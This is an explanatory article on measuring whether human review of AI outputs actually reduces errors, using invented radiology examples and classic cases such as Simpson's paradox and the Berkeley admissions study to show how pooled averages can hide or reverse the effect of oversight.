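# When Averages Hide Where Human Oversight of AI Helps

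## What does it mean to say that human oversight helps?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors or reviews an AI system's outputs or actions and can correct or stop them. For example, a hospital might use software to mark head CT scans that probably show a bleed. A radiologist looks at each scan alongside the software's reading, then either approves the reading or overrides it by making a different decision. The hospital pays for the radiologist's time mainly because the software will sometimes miss a bleed.

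*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which uses much the same example, defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which somebody has the job of monitoring the system and intervening when there is cause. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a reviewer who sits at the screen and signs every report is ineffective if this prevents no harm. The paper also points out that reviewers can introduce errors. For example, a radiologist who catches a bleed that the system missed may later overrule one of its correct readings.

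The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, lets reviewers disregard, override or reverse an output. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). A legally required reviewer may or may not improve decisions, and "improve" has no meaning without a stated comparison.

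### Three arrangements and two effects

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. With AI there are three arrangements to compare, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, call human-alone, AI-alone and human-with-AI. The oversight effect is the result when a person reviews the AI minus the result when the AI acts alone. The assistance effect is the result when a person decides with AI advice minus the result when the person decides alone.

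The assistance effect and the oversight effect can have opposite signs. Suppose, in an invented example, that radiologists working alone read 84% of head scans correctly, the software alone reads 92% correctly, and radiologists reviewing the software's readings get 89% right. The assistance effect is +5 percentage points and the oversight effect is −3. With these results, a hospital that has always relied on radiologists would gain accuracy by having them review the software's readings, but a hospital that already issues those readings unreviewed would lose accuracy by adding the same review.

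The oversight effect minus the assistance effect always equals the person's accuracy alone minus the AI's accuracy alone (here 84 − 92 = −8), because the human-with-AI result cancels out. So the better the AI becomes relative to the person, the more a good assistance effect overstates the case for oversight.

Real experiments show the same split. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes work by Cabrera and colleagues, who varied the task while keeping the participant pool, the interface and the AI's accuracy the same. The table compares two of their tasks with the invented hospital.

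| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Assistance effect | Oversight effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head scans (invented) | 84% | 92% | 89% | +5 | −3 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people, who did little better than guessing on the hotel reviews, were equally poor at judging when to trust the AI. Two tasks cannot test this hypothesis, but the figures do establish that a large assistance effect and a negative oversight effect can occur in the same experiment.

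Many studies cannot show whether human oversight improves on the AI alone, because they never measure the AI on its own. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 effect sizes from experiments with generative AI, but only 171 came with an AI-alone result. In most experiments, the person sees the AI's suggestion and then gives a final answer, and researchers compare that answer with both the person alone and the AI alone. A radiologist who must overturn a reading that will otherwise stand may well behave differently from one who merely consults it, so such experiments only approximate oversight in the strict sense.

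The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of comparison. Accuracy counts a missed bleed and a false alarm as equal, and hardly any patient would. Ben-Michael and colleagues handle this by giving a missed problem a cost of 1 and a false alarm a cost of ℓ, so that the expected loss is

loss = share of missed problems + ℓ × share of false alarms.

Suppose that in every 100 scans the software alone misses 4 bleeds and raises 6 false alarms, while the software with a reviewer misses 2 and raises 8. Accuracy is 90% either way, so the oversight effect on accuracy is zero. But if the hospital considers one missed bleed as bad as five false alarms, then ℓ is 0.2 and review cuts the loss per 100 scans from 5.2 to 3.6.

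### Two outcomes for each case, one of them missing

To compare decisions with and without human oversight, statisticians define two potential outcomes for each case. Y(1) is the outcome if a person reviews the AI on that case, and Y(0) is the outcome if the AI acts alone, with a correct final decision scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The effect of oversight on that case is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). It equals 1 if the reviewer corrects a decision the AI would have got wrong, −1 if the reviewer makes wrong a decision the AI would have got right, and 0 if review doesn't change whether the final decision is correct.

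The average effect is the mean of these differences over every case in a stated population:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

The E stands for "expected value", which here means the mean. When each case is scored as right or wrong, the average effect is the share of cases that reviewers rescue minus the share they spoil. The −3 points in the invented hospital could come from radiologists who rescue 4 scans in every 100 and spoil 7, or from radiologists who rescue none and spoil 3.

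The conditional effect is the same mean, taken only among cases that share a stated feature:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The vertical bar means "among cases where". X is a feature, such as the patient's age group, and x is one of its values, such as "over 70". Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, gives the identity relating the average effect to the conditional effects. If a population divides into two groups with shares π₁ and π₀ and conditional effects τ₁ and τ₀, the average effect is π₁τ₁ + π₀τ₀. Effects of opposite sign can offset each other in this sum.

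Nobody observes both potential outcomes for one case. Once the radiologist has reviewed a scan and the doctors have treated the patient accordingly, we cannot learn how the patient would have fared if the software's reading had gone straight to the surgeon. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Ding pictures a table with one row per case and one column for each potential outcome, where half the entries are always blank.

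Trying both arrangements in turn does not fill the blanks. Ding gives the example of a man who takes an aspirin for a headache, feels the pain go, and concludes that the aspirin worked. But the man before the pill and the man after it are two different cases, each with one outcome missing, and the headache might have passed anyway. Likewise, when a radiologist reads a scan unaided in the morning and again with the software in the afternoon, any improvement may come from looking a second time.

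Tests on archived scans come close to an exception. The software's reading is on file and experts have already settled what each scan shows, so an evaluator can score the software's reading and the reviewed reading side by side. The evaluator still has to assume, without observing it, that the hospital would have acted on exactly the filed reading if there had been no reviewer. That assumption is often reasonable for a benchmark, but it doesn't help when the outcome itself depends on the decision. When a judge sets cash bail, for instance, no one finds out whether the arrested person would have committed a crime if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat this gap, known as the selective labels problem, as the main obstacle to evaluating such decisions.

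Researchers can't observe the effect in a single case, so they estimate averages, and even these are easy to get wrong. Ding simulates 500 patients for whom a treatment does harm on average, with a true average effect of about −0.5. If a perfect doctor knows each patient's individual effect and treats only those the treatment won't hurt, the treated patients do better than the untreated by 2.17, and the treatment looks beneficial. If a clueless doctor flips a coin for each patient, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect.

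Assigning treatment by coin flip works because the coin takes no account of the patients. The treated and untreated groups are then alike on average in every respect, including how they would have fared under the other assignment, so the difference between their mean results estimates the average effect. Outside experiments, a routing rule or habit decides which cases a person reviews, and it often sends people the hard or worrying ones. Reviewed cases may then contain more errors than unreviewed ones, even where review prevents many errors.

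A randomised trial can directly estimate only the effect of what was randomised. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether a judge received an algorithm's recommendation on bail, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate the assistance effect directly from 1,891 first-arrest cases. The algorithm decided no cases alone, so for comparisons with the algorithm they could only calculate bounds, a range within which the true difference must lie.

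All this depends on two assumptions, and both are questionable for oversight. The first is that reviewing one case does not affect the outcome of any other, which is doubtful if a radiologist grows careless after forty false alarms in a shift. The second is that oversight is a single, well-defined treatment. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who supervise coding agents, AI systems that plan and carry out programming work by themselves. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and checked the code afterwards. An average effect of "oversight" across all four practices would be hard to interpret, because a manager could not put that mixture of practices in place.

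### What a segment may be made of

A segment is a group of cases, reviewers or tasks defined by features known before review. In the hospital, an analyst might separate scans taken after an accident from routine follow-ups, or senior radiologists from trainees. An analyst can also define segments by the software's confidence, if it attaches a probability to each reading, or by how severe the harm from an error would be, if someone grades that in advance. For example, the analyst could use "suspected bleed in a patient on blood thinners" but not "patients who later died", because those deaths aren't known before review.

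Timing matters because review can change whatever comes after it. Holland separates variables whose values are settled before exposure to the cause from those settled after, which may be partly a result of the cause. For example, a radiologist can override the software only on scans that a radiologist reviews, so the unreviewed scans contain no matching group to compare with the overridden ones. Cases on which the reviewer spent more than five minutes also lack a comparison group, for the same reason.

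A subtler mistake is to split the cases by whether the AI was right, which may seem legitimate because the software's reading comes before the review. If verdicts are scored only as right or wrong, review cannot lower the score on a case the AI got wrong or raise it on a case the AI got right. Any reviewer who changes verdicts, even at random, will therefore probably show a benefit in the first group and a loss in the second. This result follows largely from the scoring, and a hospital cannot act on it because nobody knows in advance which readings are wrong. A hospital can act on the software's low confidence, which is visible before anyone opens the scan.

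The average effect is still the right quantity for some decisions. Holland's example is an education director who must choose one reading programme for every first grader in a state. A hospital that must review either all of its scans or none is in much the same position. But if effects vary widely from case to case, the average may be, in Holland's words, "irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it" to someone concerned with a particular case. He suggests dividing the population and estimating the effect in each part. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the effect is not constant.

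In the interim data from Dane County, the algorithm's advice left the judges' rate of wrong decisions unchanged. That is an assistance effect of zero, but a hospital could also find an oversight effect of zero for its radiologists. This would happen if they never changed a reading that mattered, or if they corrected the AI on four scans in every hundred and introduced errors on four others. In the first case, the hospital could drop the review and lose nothing. In the second, it might do better to review only some scans, if it could tell in advance which ones would benefit.

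## How can an average hide or reverse the effect of oversight?

A pooled average can hide the effect of review when gains in some segments cancel losses in others. It can also show harm even though review helps in every segment, if people mostly reviewed the harder cases. Many writers call both of these Simpson's paradox. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) traces the paradox either to imbalance between the groups being compared or to effects that differ between subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a narrower definition in which the association has to change in every subgroup, so offsetting gains and losses do not count. The narrower definition is worth keeping because comparing reviewed and unreviewed groups with the same mix of cases corrects a reversal but does not stop gains and losses from cancelling.

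### Gains and losses that cancel

Suppose 80% of a hospital's head scans are routine and 20% are unusual, perhaps because the patient has had brain surgery. The software alone misreads 5% of the routine scans and 20% of the unusual ones. Radiologists who review its readings overrule enough correct ones to raise the error rate on routine scans to 6%, but they lower the rate on unusual scans to 16%. The table counts errors, so a negative oversight effect now means that oversight helped.

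| Segment | Share of scans | AI alone | With review | Oversight effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 5% | 6% | +1 |
| Unusual | 20% | 20% | 16% | −4 |
| All scans | 100% | 8% | 8% | 0 |

In 10,000 scans, review adds 80 errors among the routine ones and removes 80 among the unusual ones.

An overall error rate is the sum of the segments' error rates, each multiplied by that segment's share of the cases. Write p for a segment's share, r for its error rate with review and a for its error rate when the AI acts alone, and let Σ mean "add up over all segments". Then

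error rate with review = Σ p × r = 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 16% = 8%

error rate of the AI alone = Σ p × a = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

Both lines use the same shares, so subtracting one from the other gives

average effect = Σ p × (r − a) = 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.

This weighted average extends Ding's two-group identity to any number of segments, and the case mix supplies the weights.

The average effect of zero is a valid answer to whether the hospital should review every scan or none. A larger trial would only estimate that average more precisely. But if radiologists reviewed only the unusual scans, the error rate would be 7.2%, and they would do only a fifth of the work.

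The average effect also depends on the mix of cases. If u is the share of unusual scans, review changes the error rate by (1 − u) × (+1) + u × (−4) = 1 − 5u percentage points, which is zero only when u is 20%. At a hospital where 30% of scans are unusual, review removes half an error per 100 scans, and at one where 10% are unusual, it adds half an error. The two hospitals could correctly report opposite effects for their own patients, even with the same software and equally skilled radiologists.

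Segment effects are also averages, so gains and losses can cancel within a segment. *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) gives an extreme example in which half of a population responds only if treated and the other half only if untreated. The treatment changes everyone's outcome, but the response rate is 50% either way, so even a perfectly run trial would find no effect. In the hospital, the +1 for routine scans might similarly hide a kind of routine scan on which review works well. Splitting the data further can reveal such differences only if some recorded feature distinguishes the groups.

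### How routing reverses the sign

In the cancellation example, the mix of cases is the same with and without review, which is rarely true outside an experiment. Suppose the hospital can review only half of its next 1,000 scans, and the radiologists mostly choose the hard ones.

| Scans | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 errors in 100 (2%) | 16 errors in 400 (4%) |
| Hard | 120 errors in 400 (30%) | 40 errors in 100 (40%) |
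| All | 122 errors in 500 (24.4%) | 56 errors in 500 (11.2%) |

The reviewed scans have a lower error rate than the unreviewed ones among both easy and hard scans, but their pooled error rate is more than twice as high. A manager who saw only the pooled rates might well cancel the review programme.

Each pooled rate is still a weighted average, but the weights now differ. The 24.4% is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30%, because four in five reviewed scans are hard. The 11.2% is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 40%, because four in five unreviewed scans are easy. The gap between the two rates therefore reflects both the effect of review and the difference in difficulty.

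Greenland and colleagues show how to pull the two apart. We need to know how the reviewed scans would have fared without review, and if we take the unreviewed error rates as a guide, there would have been 4 errors among the 100 easy scans and 160 among the 400 hard ones. That is 164 in 500, or 32.8%. The observed gap of 13.2 points then splits into

(24.4 − 32.8) + (32.8 − 11.2) = −8.4 + 21.6.

The −8.4 is the effect of review on the scans that radiologists reviewed. The +21.6 is bias from those scans being harder to begin with. This bias is called confounding, which means that the comparison group's results differ from what the reviewed group's results would have been without review.

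An analyst can remove the bias by applying both sets of error rates to the same case mix, a method called standardisation. Half of the 1,000 scans are easy and half are hard, so an even mix is the natural choice. The error rate is then 16% with review and 22% without, an average effect of −6 points.

The effect depends on the mix of scans. It is −8.4 with the mix of the reviewed scans, as above, and −3.6 with the mix of the unreviewed scans. These figures don't conflict, because the −8.4 measures what review did for the scans that received it, the −3.6 estimates what it would do if the hospital extended it to the rest, and the −6 compares reviewing every scan with reviewing none.

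Standardisation corrects only for recorded differences. If the radiologists picked the worst-looking scans from among the hard ones, the reviewed hard scans would have had an error rate above 40% without review, and the true benefit would be larger than 6 points. Records that label these scans only as "hard" cannot show whether this happened.

A pooled error rate must lie between the lowest and highest segment rates that go into it. In the example, it can be anything from 2% to 30% with review and from 4% to 40% without. These ranges overlap, so some case mixes will produce a reversal. If review had cut the error rate on hard scans to 3%, the pooled rate with review could never exceed 3%. The pooled rate without review would still be at least 4%, so no routing rule could make review look worse.

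With the error rates in the table, the pooled figures reverse when as few as 297 of the 500 reviewed scans (about 59%) are hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed reversals. That figure may not apply to a hospital that deliberately sends hard scans to radiologists, because its tables are not random.

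Comparing results by the amount of review can mislead in the same way. Anaesthetists and other doctors often raise a drug's dose until it produces the effect they want, so the patients who respond least get the highest doses. In the pooled records, higher doses can then go with weaker effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the drug-titration paradox. Similarly, if a reviewer spends ten minutes on a baffling scan and thirty seconds on an obvious one, longer reviews will go with more errors in the records.

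### What an equal chance of review guarantees

If every segment has the same chance of review, routing cannot reverse the sign. The proof is short. Let q be the chance that a case gets reviewed, the same in every segment, and let p again be a segment's share of all cases. The cases that are both in the segment and reviewed make up q × p of the total, and the reviewed cases as a whole make up q. So the segment's share of the reviewed cases is

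(q × p) / q = p.

The same reasoning with 1 − q in place of q shows that the segment's share of the unreviewed cases is also p. Both groups therefore have the case mix of the whole population, and the difference between their pooled error rates is

Σ p × r − Σ p × a = Σ p × (r − a).

This is the weighted average from the cancellation example. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the result lies between the smallest and largest segment effects. If review lowers the error rate in every segment, every term in the sum is negative, and so is the total. But if one segment effect is +1 and another is −4, the total can be anything between them, including zero. An equal chance of review therefore rules out a reversal but not cancellation. The chance of review, q, need not be one half for the proof to hold.

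Pearl (2013) states a related theorem in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*: an action that makes an event more likely in every subpopulation must make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes. This condition is another reason to define segments by features known before review. If "hard" meant "marked as hard by the reviewing radiologist", review would itself change the number of hard scans, and the theorem would no longer apply.

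Randomisation is not enough unless hard and easy scans have the same chance of review. The 1,000 scans above could have come from a lottery that gave hard scans an 80% chance of review and easy ones 20%. The comparison within each segment would then be fair, but the pooled comparison would still show the effect in the wrong direction.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they combine several trials. Each trial may randomise properly, but if people review four-fifths of the cases in one trial and one-fifth in another, adding up the raw counts recreates the problem. The standard remedy is to compute the effect within each trial and then average the effects.

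The proof also assumes that random selection balances the reviewed and unreviewed groups exactly, but it does so only approximately. If the hospital chose 500 of the 1,000 scans at random for review, it would usually review between about 234 and 266 of the 500 hard ones, well below the 297 needed for a reversal at those error rates. With only twenty scans, a reversal by chance would be much more likely.

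### Why odds ratios behave differently

The proof works by subtracting one percentage from another. Many studies instead report odds ratios, partly because logistic regression, a standard model for right-or-wrong outcomes, produces them. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4 (0.8 / 0.2) and 60% gives odds of 1.5. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other.

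Greenland and colleagues give a numerical example that can be adapted to scans. Suppose that some scans are reviewed and others are not, and that half the scans in each group are easy and half are hard. This time we count correct readings.

| Scans | Correct with review | Correct, AI alone | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 60% | +20 | 2.67 |
| Hard | 40% | 20% | +20 | 2.67 |
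| All | 60% | 40% | +20 | 2.25 |

The difference is 20 points in every row. The odds ratio is 2.67 for both easy and hard scans but 2.25 for all scans together, so the combined ratio cannot be a weighted average of the other two.

This happens because odds do not rise in step with percentages. Going from 20% to 40% raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.67, while going from 60% to 80% raises them from 1.5 to 4. Pooling averages the percentages and then converts the result to odds, which gives a different answer from averaging the odds. With review, the odds are 4 for easy scans and 0.67 for hard ones, which average 2.33, but the pooled 60% gives odds of only 1.5. Statisticians call a measure non-collapsible if its pooled value can differ in this way from the value shared by every segment, even when both groups have the same case mix.

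If cases in every segment have the same chance of review and the segment odds ratios all point one way, the pooled odds ratio will point that way too, because odds rise whenever the percentage rises. But its size can mislead. Suppose two analysts study the same randomised trial of oversight. One includes case difficulty in the regression and reports an odds ratio of 2.67, while the other leaves it out and reports 2.25. Greenland and colleagues insist that this difference is not bias. Both figures are correct, but 2.67 applies among scans of one kind and 2.25 applies across all scans, so neither should be read as an estimate of the other.

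The pooled odds ratio can also match the ratio in each segment when the comparison is distorted. In a variant of the example, only 40% of the unreviewed scans are easy, so the AI alone gets 36% right overall and the pooled odds ratio is 2.67. This is exactly the ratio in each segment, but the two groups no longer have the same case mix, and the true ratio for the reviewed population is still 2.25. The distortion would be visible in percentage points, because the pooled difference is 24 points and the difference in each segment is 20. A study of oversight that reports odds ratios should therefore also give the underlying error rates, for each segment if possible.

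### When the case mix changes over time

A hospital that has adopted oversight will probably track the error rate on reviewed scans from month to month. If the rate climbs, the obvious explanation is that the radiologists have grown tired or complacent. Suppose the figures look like this:

| Scans | Share in January | Error rate in January | Share in June | Error rate in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
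| Routine | 80% | 6% | 50% | 5% |
| Unusual | 20% | 16% | 50% | 15% |
| All | 100% | 8% | 100% | 10% |

The radiologists have improved by a point on both kinds of scan, but the overall error rate has risen by two points because unusual scans now make up half of the total. If the software alone still gets 5% of routine scans and 20% of unusual ones wrong, it would get 12.5% of June's scans wrong without review. Review made no difference to the total in January and prevents 2.5 errors per 100 scans in June, yet the rise in the overall error rate makes oversight seem to be getting worse.

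The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a real example from baseball. In one analysis, batters strike out more often than they used to because pitchers now throw a larger proportion of difficult pitches, even though batters have become better at hitting difficult pitches and no worse at hitting easy ones.

von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, used a method that separates the two kinds of change. Early in the pandemic, the share of confirmed cases that ended in death was lower in Italy than in China in every age group, yet higher in Italy overall. Most of Italy's confirmed cases were in people aged 60 or over, while most of China's were in people between 30 and 59. To find how much of the gap came from age, the researchers asked what China's death rate would have been with Italy's mix of ages and China's own rate at each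 age. To find how much came from everything else, they kept China's mix of ages and substituted Italy's rates.

The hospital can do the same with January and June. Applying June's error rates to January's case mix gives an overall rate of 7%, so the change within segments contributes −1 point. Applying January's error rates to June's case mix gives 11%, so the change in case mix contributes +3 points. These sum exactly to the observed rise of 2 points because both segments improved by the same amount. When segments change by different amounts, there is usually a remainder, and an analyst has to state how it was allocated.

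This method can also expose a real decline. When von Kügelgen and colleagues followed the comparison through the spring of 2020, the part unrelated to age changed sign in mid-March, around when the health system reportedly collapsed in parts of Italy. After that, the older age of Italy's patients no longer explained the whole gap. However, countries tested different people, so they counted different cases. Oversight data have a similar weakness, because a hospital counts only the errors that somebody discovers.

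The average effect of oversight can change even when the reviewers do not. In the cancellation example, review changed the number of errors per 100 scans by 1 − 5u, where u is the share of unusual scans. If that share falls from 30% to 10%, review goes from removing half an error per 100 scans to adding half an error. Meanwhile, the error rate on reviewed scans falls from 9% to 7%, so a monthly chart of that rate alone would show only improvement. To detect the change, the hospital also needs an estimate of how many errors the software would have made without review.

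Comparing the same segments over time can mislead if the segments change meaning. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, but the average fell within every school-grade group from A+ to C. Schools had become more generous with grades, so students who would once have been the best in the B group now received an A−. Their move lowered the average of the B group, and it also lowered the average of the A− group because they were weaker than the students already there.

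Something similar could happen to segments based on the software's confidence. If an update raises the software's confidence scores, the easiest of the low-confidence scans move into the high-confidence group. Error rates may then rise in both groups even though no reading has changed.

### From Yule to Berkeley

Statisticians studied these problems long before AI. Yule's 1903 paper *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* distinguished the "total" association between two attributes from the "partial" associations within subgroups of the data. Critics of smallpox vaccination, for example, argued that vaccinated people escaped the disease only because they tended to be richer and to live in more sanitary conditions. Yule proposed looking only at people in sanitary conditions, or only at people in insanitary ones. If vaccination was still associated with protection within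 that group, the critics' argument was "baseless".

Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, includes an example that closely resembles the routing example. A hospital gives a useless treatment to 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women with a disease that kills 30% of men and 60% of women. When the sexes are pooled, 40% of treated patients die, compared with 52.5% of untreated patients, so the treatment seems to save lives. The textbook suggests either reporting the sexes separately or treating the same proportion of each. It also warns that doctors may choose milder cases for treatment, perhaps without realising it. That would make a treatment look better than it is, whereas sending the worrying cases to reviewers makes oversight look worse than it is.

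Simpson's 1951 paper has a table of 52 patients in which half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. But among men, 61% recover with the treatment and 57% without it, and among women, 44% recover with it and 40% without it. Simpson wrote that such a treatment "can hardly be rejected as valueless to the race".

Both segment effects in that table are positive, so the tie doesn't come from cancellation. It arises because men, who recover more often, make up a third of the treated patients and more than half of the untreated. If both groups had the same mix as the full data, 20 men to 32 women, the recovery rates would be 51% with the treatment and 47% without. When an evaluation of oversight reports no overall difference, the cause could therefore be cancellation or a difference in mix, and telling which requires each segment's results and its share of each group.

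According to Pearl, Cohen and Nagel gave an example of sign reversal in 1934, but neither Yule nor Simpson gave one. Blyth named the paradox in 1972 and used it to challenge the sure-thing principle of decision theory, which says that if you would prefer an option whether or not some event occurs, you should prefer it before you know whether the event occurs.

Blyth imagined betting on a patient's recovery. Treated patients recover more often than untreated ones in each of two hospitals, but less often when the hospitals are combined. Someone who doesn't know the patient's hospital should therefore bet on an untreated patient. Pearl resolved this by separating bets from actions. Learning that a patient was treated gives a clue about which hospital the patient was in, but deciding to treat the patient doesn't change the hospital, so the sure-thing principle still holds for the decision.

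The best-known real case is the study of graduate admissions at Berkeley by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975). Figures in DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* show that 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and that the university admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Department by department, the pattern largely disappeared. Research Features' *Simple formula demystifies Simpson’s paradox* reports that four of the 85 departments showed significant bias against women and six against men. The six largest departments had these results:

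| Department | Applicants | Women among applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |

Few women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, and many applied to departments that rejected most people. Across all six departments, about 45% of men and 30% of women were admitted. When University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* applies the standardisation described above, giving men and women the same mix of departments, the rates become 39% for men and 43% for women.

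The Berkeley admissions data are not a pure Simpson's reversal, because men did slightly better than women in departments C and E. The standardised figures also hide differences between departments. Nearly all of the four-point advantage for women comes from department A, where only 108 women applied, and the small differences in the other five departments almost cancel out. Whether to compare within departments depends on the question, since an applicant's gender may influence which department they choose.

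## When pooled and segmented figures disagree, which should guide the decision?

In the routing example, the segments gave the right answer and the pooled figures gave the wrong one. It would be natural to conclude that a finer breakdown is always closer to the truth, but it isn't. Here are invented results for 800 scans in two groups, A and B:

| Group | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 errors in 300 (4%) | 2 errors in 100 (2%) |
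| B | 16 errors in 100 (16%) | 42 errors in 300 (14%) |
| All | 28 errors in 400 (7%) | 44 errors in 400 (11%) |

Reviewed scans have a higher error rate in both groups, A and B, but a lower one overall. Whether the hospital should keep the review depends on what the two groups are.

Suppose A contains sharp images and B contains blurred ones, and the radiologists mostly chose to review the sharp ones. The segmented figures should then guide the decision. Review adds two errors per 100 scans in both groups, but it looks better in the pooled figures because the reviewed scans were mostly the easier ones.

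Now suppose a coin flip decided which scans the radiologists reviewed, and A contains patients who had a second scan before the final reading. Radiologists order second scans much more often than the software does, and second scans prevent errors. This time the pooled figures are right, and review cuts the error rate from 11% to 7%. A hospital that relied on the segmented figures would drop a programme that prevents more than a third of its errors.

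Pearl credits Lindley and Novick with showing in 1981 that the combined table can be the right guide in one context and the separate tables in another, even when the data are identical. *Causal inference*, a 2017 book review, describes the same demonstration with a drug trial in which only the label changes, from "gender" to "blood pressure after treatment". No statistical test can choose between the tables, because the choice depends on knowing what causes what, and the tables don't contain that information.

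Simpson's 1951 paper already contained both situations. Simpson preferred the separate tables for men and women in the patient example described earlier, but the combined table in a second example about a pack of cards. *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (Hernán, Clayton and Keiding, 2011), which Pearl cites, traced the difference to causal structure. Gender was a common cause of the other two variables, while the paint on the cards was a common effect. *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox* (Arah, 2008) likewise treats the paradox as a question of when to adjust for a variable, meaning when to compare only cases that share the same value of it.

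Some philosophers reject Pearl's account of why people find reversals surprising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that a reversal among coloured marbles in two bags is just as surprising, although no causation is involved. But they offer no general rule for which table to act on, so their objection does not undermine Pearl's advice about decisions.

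### Features that drive both routing and error

In its simplest form, a confounder is a variable that influences both whether a person reviews a case and whether the final decision is wrong. Image quality is the confounder in the first story. Pearl draws these influences as arrows, here from image quality to review and from image quality to error. The two arrows form a "back-door path", which makes review and error associated even if review has no effect on error.

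Pearl's back-door criterion has two conditions for a variable that an analyst wants to adjust for. Review must not influence the variable, directly or through other variables, and adjusting for it must block every back-door path. If both hold, the error rate that would follow from reviewing every scan is

P(error | do(review)) = Σ P(error | review, z) × P(z).

The "do" marks an action rather than an observation that somebody happened to review the scan. P(z) is the share of all scans with the value z, so the formula is the standardisation used earlier, with an added condition for when it is valid. In the first story, half of the 800 scans are sharp, so the formula gives 10% with review and 8% without.

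### What review itself changes

A mediator is a variable through which review has its effect, such as the second scan. To see why adjusting for it misleads, divide the patients by what would happen to them under each arrangement. These invented groups produce exactly the totals in the first table:

| When the patient gets a second scan | Patients in every 400 | Errors, AI alone | Errors with review |
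|---|---|---|---|
| With or without review | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Only with review | 200 | 26 | 10 |
| Never | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| All | 400 | 44 | 28 |

Review helps the middle group and harms nobody. But the patients in that group count towards B when the AI acts alone and towards A when a radiologist reviews the scan. Adding them to A raises its error rate, because their rate is 5% and the patients already there have a rate of 2%. Removing them from B also raises its error rate, because only the patients with a 16% rate remain. Both groups look worse, much as the SAT averages fell in every grade group.

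Sometimes an analyst does want to exclude a mediator's contribution. Von Kügelgen and colleagues treated age as a mediator in their comparison of Italy and China, because the choice of country affects how old the confirmed cases are. They call the part of the gap that comes from age the indirect effect and the rest the direct effect. Their formulas, applied to the scans, give a direct effect of +2 points and an indirect effect of −6, which sum to the total effect of −4.

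If review helps only through second scans, the direct effect is zero and even that +2 is wrong. The formulas assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. That assumption fails here because the patients who never get a second scan are also the hardest to read. Assigning review by coin flip makes the estimate of the total effect trustworthy, but not the estimate of the direct effect.

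Reviewers' effort is another mediator. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of misinforming reviewers about a drafting system's error rate. When reviewers were told the rate was 3% although it was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. In every condition tested, reviewers who looked up a line exposing the error always corrected it. An analyst who compared only those reviews would therefore find that the false reassurance did no harm.

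Habits also change with experience. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the effect of AI advice into an immediate effect, when a person first receives it, and a habituation effect, the further change from having received it before. If advice adds 4 points of accuracy at first and growing carelessness then takes away 4, the overall effect is zero. A study of first-time users would miss the loss. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials Wang and Baiocchi examined dealt with such changes in behaviour.

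This also exposes a weakness in flipping a coin for every scan. A radiologist who switches between the two arrangements carries habits from one to the other. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the result, and they propose randomising when each decision-maker starts or stops receiving advice.

### Selection on a common consequence

A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Looking only at cases where it has a particular value can make those two appear related even if they aren't. Pearl's example is two independent coin flips. If you know that at least one came up tails and you learn that the first was heads, you can conclude that the second was tails.

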